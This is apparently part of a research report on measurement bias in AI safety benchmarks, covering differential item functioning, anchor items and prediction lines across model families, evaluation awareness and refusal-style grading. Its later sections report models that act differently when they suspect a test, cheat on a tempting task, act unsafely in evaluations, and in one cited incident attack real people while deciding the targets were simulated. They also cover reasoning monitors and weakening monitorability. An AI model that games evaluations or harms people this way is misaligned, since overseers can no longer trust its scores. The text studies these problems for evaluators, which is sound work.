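A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. Real items are unlikely to have a ratio of exactly 1, so Educational Testing Service sorts items by the size of the difference. On its scale, a ratio above about 1.9 is large and one below about 1.5 is negligible. A ratio of 5 is very large, but with only 40 models it could be due to chance. The p-value is 0.04, or 0.09 with a common correction for small counts. An analyst who checks 400 items should also expect about 20 to have p-values below 0.05 even if none has DIF.

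Both families pass a second item 40% of the time in the lower band and 80% in the upper. Fifteen of the first family's 20 models are in the upper band, compared with five of the second family's. The first family therefore passes the item 70% of the time overall and the second 50%, but the common odds ratio is exactly 1. The gap comes from a real difference between the families, and the item measures both in the same way.

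This procedure can miss non-uniform DIF, because a ratio above 1 in one band may cancel a ratio below 1 in another. Logistic regression can detect it by using a model's trait, its family and the product of the two to predict whether the model passes the item. The product term corresponds to the difference in slopes between two prediction lines.

### The HarmBench audit

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct published test of this kind. It uses data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard run by researchers at Stanford. Four of the leaderboard's datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%, which leaves little difference between models to study. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67%.

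The audit covers 81 models and 398 HarmBench items. Of these items, 199 are "standard" and ask directly for something harmful, 99 are "contextual" and place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Two AI models graded every response on a five-point scale, and a response passed only if both gave it the top score.

Matching models on a single trait makes sense only if one trait explains the responses, so Stewart and colleagues checked this first. They hid a fifth of the responses and predicted them from the rest. The best statistical model with one trait gave the actual responses a typical probability of 72%. Using a separate trait for each type of item raised this to 77%, and predictions improved in all five random divisions of the data. The standard and contextual traits correlated at 0.79, but the copyright trait correlated with them at only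 0.45 and 0.60. The researchers suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, rather than on whether it judges the request harmful. Copyright doesn't fully explain the result, because two traits still predicted the responses better than one after those items were removed.

To compare developers, the team required at least eight models from each, which left only OpenAI, with 21, and Anthropic, with 11. Their average pass rates were similar, at 0.866 and 0.889. The team also compared 48 closed models with 33 open ones, and the averages of these two groups were far apart, at 0.776 and 0.507. In each comparison, the team sorted the models into three bands by trait and applied the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to every item.

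To decide which results to flag, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses in which no item had DIF. They set the strict cut-off at a level that one or more items exceeded in only 5% of the simulations. They set the lenient cut-off separately for each item, and about one item in 20 would exceed it by chance.

| Trait used for matching | Items | OpenAI v. Anthropic: strict | OpenAI v. Anthropic: lenient | Closed v. open: strict | Closed v. open: lenient |
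|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 398 | 13 | 94 | 0 | 41 |
| Standard | 199 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 13 |
| Contextual | 99 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Copyright | 100 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 16 |

When the team matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on a single score, 13 items exceeded the strict cut-off. When they matched the models separately for each type of item, only one did. Logistic regression gave a similar result, as the number of flags fell from 17 to two. Dividing the items by subject instead of type also removed most of the flags, but two remained in cybercrime under Mantel-Haenszel and four under the regression.

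The lenient counts fell much less, from 94 to 50, when chance alone would produce about 20. The excess could reflect many small differences between developers, or it could arise because models from one developer are related, which the simulations do not model. Stewart and colleagues warn that this clustering may also have inflated the number of flags under the single score.

The strict flags could have disappeared for two reasons. One is that the items were fair but the single score was a poor basis for matching. Imagine a model from developer P that passes 90 of 100 standard items and 60 of 100 copyright items, and a model from developer Q that passes 70 and 80. Both pass 150 in total, so the analyst treats them as equally safe. The standard items then seem unfairly easy for P, and the copyright items unfairly easy for Q. When the analyst matches on standard items alone, the two models are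 no longer compared with each other, and the apparent unfairness disappears.

The other explanation is that narrower matching hid a real fault. Suppose Q's models do well on copyright items only because they never memorised the texts, and would reproduce them if they could. Every copyright item would then overstate Q's tendency to refuse. The analyst estimates the copyright trait from those same items, so Q's estimate would also be too high. Matching on it would pair Q's models with P models that have a stronger tendency to refuse, and no item would stand out.

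Stewart and colleagues leave the matter open because both explanations fit their results. Truong and Koyejo (2026) make the general point in *AI Measurement Science*, the textbook from Stanford AIMS Lab, that quite different underlying structures can produce the same responses, so the responses alone can't establish what a test measures. Further evidence would have to come from outside the test. For copyright, a researcher could check whether Q's models can continue the protected texts at all.

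No items were strictly flagged for differential item functioning between closed and open models, despite a large gap in average scores (0.776 against 0.507). The gap alone is therefore no reason to think HarmBench is unfair to open models. But "open" covers models from many developers, including Meta, Alibaba and IBM, so an item that is too hard for one developer's models and too easy for another's could look fair on average.

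The small number of models also limits both comparisons. Anthropic's 11 models are spread over three bands, so a typical band holds three or four. If one model in such a band responds differently, the band's pass rate moves by 25 points or more, so only a very large difference could exceed the strict cut-off. The newest models in the data date from late 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.

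### What the scores have in common

Even within HarmBench, the items seem to measure more than one trait. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analyzed eight safety benchmarks, with 5,067 usable items and up to 192 models. They estimated each model's trait separately on each benchmark, then looked for a smaller number of traits that would explain the correlations between those estimates. The second step used the 134 models with valid scores on every item.

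One underlying trait explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers call the three refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they say the data don't clearly show whether there are two or three. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated. HarmBench and another refusal benchmark, SORRY-Bench, ranked models in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. Models that scored higher on these two tended to score lower on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look dangerous.

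An average over such benchmarks is a bad way to compare families. If a developer trains its models to refuse more requests of every kind, their scores will rise on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench and fall on OR-Bench-Hard, so their average will depend mostly on how many benchmarks of each kind it includes. A prediction line that uses the average could then fit one family well and another badly, only because the two have the same average but different scores on the individual benchmarks. Scoring each trait separately would avoid this.

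The names of the traits may also be misleading. The contextual-harm trait is based on AdvBench, which consists of plain harmful requests, and Health-ORSC. Only these two of the eight benchmarks grade responses by searching for particular strings of text, so the trait may partly reflect the grading method. If so, a family that phrases its refusals unusually would get a low score for contextual harm even if its responses were safe.

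The study doesn't test whether items work the same way in every family. The researchers estimated one set of item difficulties and discriminations for each benchmark from all developers' models together, which assumes they do. Estimating a separate set for each family would require far more models. When the researchers split their models into random halves, the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Statistically adjusting extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%. Each half had up to 96 models, while even Alibaba's Qwen family had only 36 in the whole study.

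In a forum summary of the work, also titled *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the researchers warn that their item estimates are specific to the models they studied and that future models will need their own calibration. This matters most for shortened tests. They found that about ten items, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could reproduce the rankings on several benchmarks with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, which saves a regulator a lot of money. But a single item with DIF makes up a tenth of a ten-item test, compared with 1/296 of the HarmBench version they used. Some items may also have DIF for a family left out of the calibration without anyone knowing.

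Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families. They gave benchmarks with similar stated aims the same label, such as "refusal" or "bias", and set aside eight that were too easy or had formatting problems. Capability benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. Many of the correlations among benchmarks for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content were near zero or negative.

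Responses to individual items showed the same pattern. For each pair of benchmarks, the team predicted hidden responses with one shared trait and then with two separate traits. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect prediction), using separate traits improved accuracy on average by 0.012 for pairs of capability benchmarks with the same label and by 0.032 for pairs of safety benchmarks. A concept like bias may cover several distinct things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

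The scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than the label did. When the comparison included three formats, sharing a format had about twice the effect of sharing a label. Some benchmarks also seemed to measure something other than the property they were labeled with. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the passage gives no clue, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may get this wrong because it is biased or because it reasons poorly, and BBQ's accuracy scores correlated more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. A model family that is good at reasoning could therefore seem less biased than it is.

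Anyone who claims that one family is "safer at refusing" therefore has to name the benchmark. One refusal benchmark may favour developer P and another developer Q, even if neither contains an item with DIF, because the two measure different traits. A DIF test checks whether a benchmark measures its trait the same way in each family. It doesn't show whether that trait drives the harm in real use.

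IRT also assumes that, among models with the same level of the trait, the response to one item doesn't help predict the response to another. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 models on a leaderboard of capability tests and found that items remained associated under every structure they tried. Ten variations on one prompt in a safety benchmark would have this effect. A quirk in how one family responds to that prompt could then appear as ten separate cases of DIF, or it could shift the family's estimated trait and not show up as DIF at all. The study also found that information about who contributed a model explained about 9% of the variance relevant to the rankings, more than its architecture did. If safety tests are similar, comparing developers is more likely to reveal DIF than comparing architectures.

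### The anchor problem

Every DIF test has to assume that some items are fair. In the IRT formula, the probability of passing depends only on the difference between the trait and the difficulty, θ − *b*, so adding 1 to the trait of every model in a family and 1 to the difficulty of every item for that family leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A family that is one unit riskier than the others therefore has the same probabilities of passing as a family that is just as safe as the others but for which every item is one unit harder.

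To separate the two, the analyst needs anchors, items that he assumes work the same way in both families. His choice of anchors can determine the answer. In this invented example, he estimates the difficulty of four items separately for each developer, setting each developer's average trait to zero.

| Item | Difficulty for P's models | Difficulty for Q's models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
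| 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |

Two accounts predict the same responses, and the choice of anchor items determines which one we get. With items 1 to 3 as anchors, Q's models are one unit riskier than P's, and item 4 is unfairly easy for them. With item 4 as the anchor, the two developers' models are equally safe, and items 1 to 3 are unfairly hard for Q's.

Analysts usually choose as anchors the items that agree with the majority. Briggs describes an algorithm that starts by treating every item as unbiased, flags those that look unusual, re-estimates the traits without relying on them, and repeats this until it flags the same items twice in a row. In the example it would probably keep items 1 to 3, which would be a mistake if P had trained on leaked copies of them. Briggs notes that if every item is biased against a group, no comparison within the test can distinguish the bias from a real difference.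 Stewart and colleagues didn't select anchors because they doubted that 21 and 11 models were enough to do it reliably.

Faults that affect a whole test are quite likely with AI, and an experiment by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shows how hard they are to detect. The researchers told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. They then checked each set of responses for improbable patterns, such as passing hard items while failing easy ones, with a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models. The check caught 90% of the cases when the instruction applied to only one category of harm, but 35% when it applied to every item, because most of the models then looked like safer ones.

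Comparing each model's result with an earlier estimate of that model's trait caught 84% of the cases in which the instruction applied to every item. This check depends on an estimate from outside the test, which a regulator would not have for a new developer's first model. A model that had learned to evade the check might also be harder to catch than one following an instruction.

Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, considered both tests for differential item functioning (DIF) and comparisons of prediction lines. They concluded that methods using only observed scores can't, in general, show whether a test measures two groups the same way.

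### Why fair items can still give biased forecasts

Even an analyst who had reliable anchors and found no DIF could not assume that one prediction line would fit every family. In 1997 Roger Millsap showed that invariant measurement and invariant prediction are usually incompatible, contrary to what many psychologists had assumed about groups of people. *The Attack of the Psychometricians* (Borsboom, 2006) summarises the result. When two groups differ in their average trait, a test that measures both in the same way will generally have a different prediction line for each, and if one line fits both, the test must be measuring them differently.

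The reason is the measurement error that can separate the lines of two families with different average risk. To see what it would take to bring the lines back together, let *r* be the reliability of the scores and Δμ the difference between the families' average risk, in log units. For one line to fit both families, the test would have to inflate the riskier family's scores by

$$s = \frac{1-r}{r}\,\Delta\mu.$$

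With a reliability of 0.7 and a tenfold difference in average risk, *s* is 0.43 log units, or a factor of 2.7. A model from the riskier family would have to fail the test's items 2.7 times as often as an equally risky model from the other family. A developer could rightly call the items that produce this gap unfair, but removing them would make the shared forecast worse.

Both kinds of invariance can hold if the test has no measurement error, or if the trait has the same average and spread in both families. Olivera Aguilar explains that even equal slopes require the same spread. The result also assumes that a single trait underlies both the score and the outcome and that the relations are linear. Real rates of harm also depend on users and filters, which could happen to bring two developers' lines together or push them further apart.

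Finding no DIF doesn't justify applying OpenAI's prediction line to another developer's models. Even if the test is fair, the line's predictions will tend to be too low for a riskier family and too high for a safer one. If one line fits two developers with different average risk, that is not evidence that the items are fair, and may be a reason to examine them.

The direction of a forecast error can help identify its cause. Millsap's later paper, *Group Differences in Regression Intercepts* (1998), gives conditions under which two groups can have different intercepts even though the test measures both in the same way. As Olivera Aguilar explains, the group with the higher average must then also have the higher regression line. So if a family scores as safer than the reference family but turns out worse than forecast, measurement error can't be the cause, because it would make the family turn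 out better than forecast. Other possible causes include leaked prompts that inflate the family's scores, or users who make more dangerous requests.

Items that work the same way in every family don't produce equal error rates either. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) considers two groups that have the same spread on a trait but different averages, and a test that measures the trait in the same way in both. Applied to AI models with a common cut-off, its result is that the test catches a larger share of the truly risky models in the riskier family, and a model flagged there is more likely to be truly risky. A model that passes is more likely to be truly safe if it comes from the safer family. A difference in miss rates between families is therefore not evidence of a faulty item or a biased forecast.

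Borsboom and colleagues think that psychologists should prefer invariant measurement to invariant prediction if they must choose. One of their reasons is that predictive bias depends on which outcome the researcher chooses and when they measure it, while measurement bias concerns only the trait at the time of the test. This is a good reason if the aim is to treat people with the same ability alike. It matters less to a regulator, who cares about one particular outcome and would accept an odd test that forecast it well. But a regulator who ignores measurement won't know why a forecast works, or whether it will still work after a developer changes how it trains its models.

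Analysts who have outcome data can test measurement and prediction together. Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues (2019), in *High-Stakes Testing Case Study*, did so with SAT scores and first-year grades from 176 colleges. They rejected the hypothesis that the mathematics section worked the same way for Black and White students in 74.5% of the cohorts in which they compared the two groups. On average, Black students scored nearly a third of a standard deviation lower on that section than White students with the same underlying ability. When the researchers allowed for measurement error, almost a quarter of the significant differences between groups in the intercepts for predicting grades were no longer significant. Most remained, so measurement error was not the only cause.

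Their method still assumes that at least one measure, the anchor, works the same way for both groups. An equivalent study of AI would need both item responses and real rates for each model, with models from at least two developers.

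## When some models recognise the test more than others

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, or its tendency to say so. A model that recognises a safety evaluation may behave more cautiously on every item. Its score would then understate its risk, and comparing the items wouldn't reveal this. If the size of this effect differs between model families, a single prediction line fitted to all of them will be biased.

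Let *u* be the rate at which a model gives harmful answers when it doesn't suspect a test, *q* the share of test items on which it does suspect one, and *ku* its rate of harmful answers on those items. Its failure rate on the whole test is

$$\text{test rate} = u\,(1 - q + qk).$$

If *k* is 1, the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, so recognition causes no error, whatever the value of *q*. In this invented example, both families receive the same requests in the test and in real use, and neither suspects a test in real use.

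| | Family P | Family Q |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers when the model suspects no test | 20% | 20% |
| Share of test items on which it suspects one | 90% | 50% |
| Harmful answers on those items | 20% | 4% |
| Failure rate on the whole test | 20% | 12% |
| Harmful answers in real use | 20% | 20% |

P's models recognise the test far more often than Q's, yet their score is accurate. Q's models recognise half of the test and behave better on that half, so a prediction line fitted to P forecasts 12% for Q, when the real rate is 20%.

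The line also corrects for the effect of awareness in the reference family. Suppose that P's models, like Q's, give harmful answers on 4% of the items they recognise. Their failure rate on the test falls to 5.6%, and a line fitted to them multiplies test rates by about 3.6 to reach the real 20%. For Q's 12%, the same line gives a forecast of 43%. Q's score still understates its risk, but the forecast is now more than twice the real rate. If the two families had the same *q* and *k*, there would be no predictive bias, however much awareness lowered their scores. So a high rate of awareness in one family is not enough to show that a shared line is biased.

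### Asking a model and reading its reasoning

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in several ways. A separate copy of the model read a complete transcript and judged whether it came from real use or an evaluation. A monitor read the reasoning GPT-5.2 had written during the task and looked for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation. Another monitor looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work.

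| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated use | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

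Scheming here means pursuing hidden aims, and reward hacking means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. The model classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests across all the traditional evaluations.

A direct question measures whether the model can recognise a test, but not whether the thought came up while it was working. The detector seems to have relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Its false alarms in real traffic came largely from users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

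Reading a model's reasoning can show that it thought about being tested, but misses any awareness it didn't write down. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of tests. The scheming tests comprise 15 datasets, but roughly 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts came from a single dataset about sabotaging a safety evaluation. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in 43.7% of those. In the other 14 datasets combined, the rate was about 1.8%, and in eight of them it was zero. A developer could therefore report almost any rate from zero to 44% for GPT-5.2, depending on which tests it ran.

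The measured rate also depends on the grader. In real traffic, the monitor counted 18 mentions per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2, while the grader that Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts counted 10.3 in a different sample. That grader counted only 2.2 for GPT-5.4, so two releases from the same developer can differ almost fivefold.

A model can also mention a test without acting on it. The team had monitors rate, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming affected the model's decisions. The ratings averaged 50.5 for the scheming tests, 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 for real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) likewise reports that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. But the ratings are a monitor's interpretation of what the model wrote. To measure *k*, researchers have to change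 what the model believes about its situation and see whether its behaviour changes.

### Thirty-seven open models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of families in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, which covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They count seven families, but treat Qwen2 and Qwen3, for example, as separate families. The seven come from four developers: Alibaba, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

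Each model first classified 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. The researchers scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Twenty-four of the 37 models did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators.

Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, raised the score by between 0.05 and 0.17 within a family. A tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07, and letting a model reason before it answered made almost no difference. Instruction-tuned models of similar size scored about the same across developers, with Gemma2-9B at 0.676, Qwen3-8B at 0.675 and Llama3.1-8B at 0.644. Google's Gemma3-12B scored only 0.624 despite being newer and larger than Gemma2-9B, so the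 developer alone is a poor guide to how well a model detects tests.

Some of this skill was only a reaction to format. To separate format from purpose, Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts in which some evaluations look like casual chat and some real requests look like benchmark questions. Gemma2-9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama3.1-8B's from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. Both models tended to call anything in benchmark format a test. The best score on these prompts was 0.622, from a model with only a billion parameters.

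This means *q* depends on the combination of model and test. If a regulator rewrites an exam-style evaluation as ordinary conversation, awareness may fall sharply in one family and hardly at all in another. A comparison of the two families on the old version would then be weak evidence of how they compare on the new one.

The researchers then tested whether framing changed what models did by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, with and without an added description of the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests. Compliance fell to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and to 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical had little effect on average, but raised compliance in a few mid-sized models, including by 30.1 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. The largest fall in any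 model under the "real" or "graded" descriptions was 44.3 points. Of the 140 combinations of model and description, 21 showed a significant change, compared with only one when a cruder keyword search was used to grade the responses.

Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores overstate how safely models behave in real use, but their averages don't clearly support this. If models were more careful because they suspected a test, telling them about a grader should have made them more careful, and telling them the situation was real should have made them less careful. Instead, both descriptions made them more careful, the "real" one slightly more so. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters has this effect. The results for individual models do show that the same sentence can shift one model's score by tens of points and leave another's unchanged.

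Fewer refusals didn't always mean more harm, either. In a separate experiment with 2,587 pairs of prompts, a DeepSeek model built on Llama refused outright 16.5% of the time when the prompt described a task as real and 10.7% when it described the task as hypothetical. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, and compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. A safety score based on refusals would therefore have worsened much more than one based on compliance.

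Finally, the team compared six measures of awareness and its effects, including detection in chat transcripts, detection with format controlled, signals inside the network and sensitivity to framing. Only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were better at detecting tests were less affected by how harmful requests were framed, with a correlation of −0.79, or −0.77 after adjusting for model size. At least for this kind of framing, there is therefore less reason to distrust the scores of the better detectors than those of the worse ones.

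The other 14 correlations could still be real but too small to detect. Even 35 independent models would give only an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.46, and these models are far from independent. The study counts Qwen3 with and without its reasoning mode as two models, although both use the same weights.

A model can also distinguish prompts internally without showing it in its answers. When the researchers reworded questions about whether developers were overseeing the model, Gemma2-9B's accuracy fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%. A classifier trained on its internal activations could still separate the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, though a simpler classifier stayed near chance. A model family that answers such questions badly may therefore still have the information it would need to behave differently.

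### Figures for frontier models

Developers usually report how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). For its recent Claude models, Anthropic also has an investigator review each transcript from an automated audit, using tools for interpreting the model's internal activations, and a judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. The share of transcripts scoring that high was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2. A line fitted to the earlier models might not fit the latest one, even within the same family.

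These figures come from a forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, which criticises Anthropic for not reporting whether the choices became safer or riskier, or by how much. The criticism is fair, because the audit gives a strict version of *q* but almost no information about *k*.

Outside researchers have trouble comparing developers' models because they see different amounts of each model's reasoning. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, looked for signs that models suspected a test during hazardous tasks. These signs appeared in 19% of episodes in which the model responded once, and in 6% of those in which it kept acting and receiving feedback. Most cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Claude Fable 5.2 showed no sign of suspicion, but the researchers had only summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI's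 models returned their reasoning too rarely to support a firm conclusion.

| Model | Rate | What it counts | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 26.8% | Reasoning that mentions an alignment test | OpenAI's tests for scheming |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% | Internal signs that awareness shaped a choice | Anthropic's automated audit |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0% | Suspicion in summaries of reasoning | Simulated robot control |

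These rates are a poor basis for ranking developers. GPT-5.2's rate was 26.8% on the tests for scheming but 1.2% on those for reward hacking, a bigger difference than the 16 points between it and Mythos 5.2 in the table. A fair comparison would use the same tasks, definition and grader for every model, with equal access to each model's reasoning.

A model's written reasoning may become a worse guide to whether it recognises a test. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) draw on pre-release tests of frontier models at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. They report that many of the properties that help monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A fall in stated awareness could then mean either that a model suspects tests less often or that it writes down less of its thinking.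 *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

### Whether awareness changes some scores more than others

Studies of how awareness affects behaviour have had mixed results. The same paper on disposition drift cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) manipulated the internal signals associated with awareness and found effects that varied between models in both size and direction. If the direction varies, a shared line could be too low for one family and too high for another.

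Two other experiments of this kind suggest the same. Nayan and colleagues altered the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at three layers. The model complied with more harmful requests when they pushed the activations towards "evaluation" and fewer when they pushed them towards "deployment", a change of about 7.5 points either way. Random changes to the activations had no such effect. Anthropic found the opposite in Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI. When its researchers suppressed signals for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. So a test that both models recognised might make Llama look riskier than it is and Claude look safer. But the two models differ greatly in capability, and suppressing a signal for suspicious content may do more than remove awareness of a test.

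In a simpler experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher who writes as peralice added a sentence to the prompt telling models that their environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on a task designed to tempt it fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If recognising a test has the same effect as this sentence, a line fitted to Fable 5.1 would under-predict Fable 5.2's cheating when it doesn't recognise a test by a factor of about 4.5. This estimate comes from one task and one added sentence, which the researcher picked as the most "telling" change from an earlier post, and the researcher describes the results as very tentative. The experiment also shows why the absence of suspicion in Fable 5.2's reasoning summaries is weak reassurance.

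The effect was smaller in the robot benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in half of all episodes, the measured unsafe rate would be 31.5% and the real rate would be 39%, about 1.2 times as high. OpenAI's forecasts for its own models had a larger typical error than that. Suspicion may not be the cause, since an obviously staged danger could prompt both suspicion and caution. The other two open models also behaved unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But in one episode, a model decided it was in a simulated evaluation, guessed that the evaluators wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it despite the danger.

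A model may also behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation. During a cybersecurity evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

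Newer models behaved better in this scenario, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models recognised the test. Better training should carry over to real use, but if the models improved because they recognised the test, a forecast of their misbehaviour in real use would be too low.

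Only a comparison with real use can show whether a safety evaluation overstates or understates risk. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models working as agents on long tasks at OpenAI. They compared how the agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the evaluations, so the tests overstated their risk, whereas the usual worry is that tests understate it.

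The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. An agent that thinks a test rewards persistence, for example, might push past a restriction that it would respect when working for a real user. To check the cause, Hsu and Arnesen changed the prompts. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one moved its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The sentence about a benchmark that measures agent behaviour may have affected Fable 5.2 because it hints at the objective.

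Two families could therefore recognise a test equally often and still need different prediction lines if only one guesses its purpose correctly. Counting how often models mention a test would not show this difference. A developer could check for it by recording what each model takes the objective to be and comparing that with the gap between the model's behaviour in tests and in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do.

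## Differences in training, prompting and grading

A model's score can be misleading even if the model never suspects a test. Scores also depend on how the developer trained the model to refuse, whether training included items similar to the test's, how testers prompt the model and which model grades the answers. Like evaluation awareness, these factors bias a shared prediction line only if they shift one family's scores more than another's.

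### Refusal style

The simplest way to score a response to a harmful request is to check whether the model refused, and to count anything else as a failure. That made sense when developers trained models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. OpenAI changed its approach with GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. During training, each answer to a sensitive request gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

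$$r = h \times s.$$

A detailed harmful answer gets no reward because its safety score is zero, and a bare refusal gets little because it is safe but unhelpful. The model gets the most reward by leaving out the dangerous details and giving whatever help is safe, such as general information or a better alternative.

A test that counts only refusals as safe would mark many of these answers as failures. A prediction line fitted to models that refuse outright would then overestimate the risk of models trained in the new way.

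To compare the two approaches, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3, which had learned to refuse, with GPT-5 Thinking. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT and graded each answer on its content, not on whether it was a refusal. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on requests that could be innocent or harmful and by 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, the new training left safety on malicious requests about the same but raised the helpfulness of safe answers by more than one point on a four-point scale. Bare refusals get the lowest mark on that scale, so the retrained model probably gave far fewer of them and would have looked less safe if graded by counting refusals.

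Grading every answer as safe or unsafe doesn't entirely remove the problem. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. A formula fitted to o3 that predicts serious harm from the rate of unsafe answers would therefore over-predict for GPT-5 by a factor of about 2.9.

Some tests recognise refusals by their wording. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, searches the first 20 characters of a response for phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". Its researchers checked by hand that the list covered the refusals they saw, but the wording of refusals changes over time. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied how models phrase refusals, mainly by giving 200 harmful prompts to 16 models. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024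 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in at most 4%.

Suppose an old model and a new one each refuse 90 of 100 harmful requests, and a test counts a response as a refusal only if it contains an apology. If the old model apologises in 90% of its refusals and the new one in 4%, the test will give them failure rates of 19% and 96%, when both should be 10%. Checking for a longer list of refusal phrases would work better, since 90% of the refusals in the study were explicit. The other 10% only implied that the model had declined, and 39% of all refusals went on to provide a safe alternative. Apology rates also varied within families, with Qwen3-8B apologising in 14% of its refusals and Qwen3-32B in 61%.

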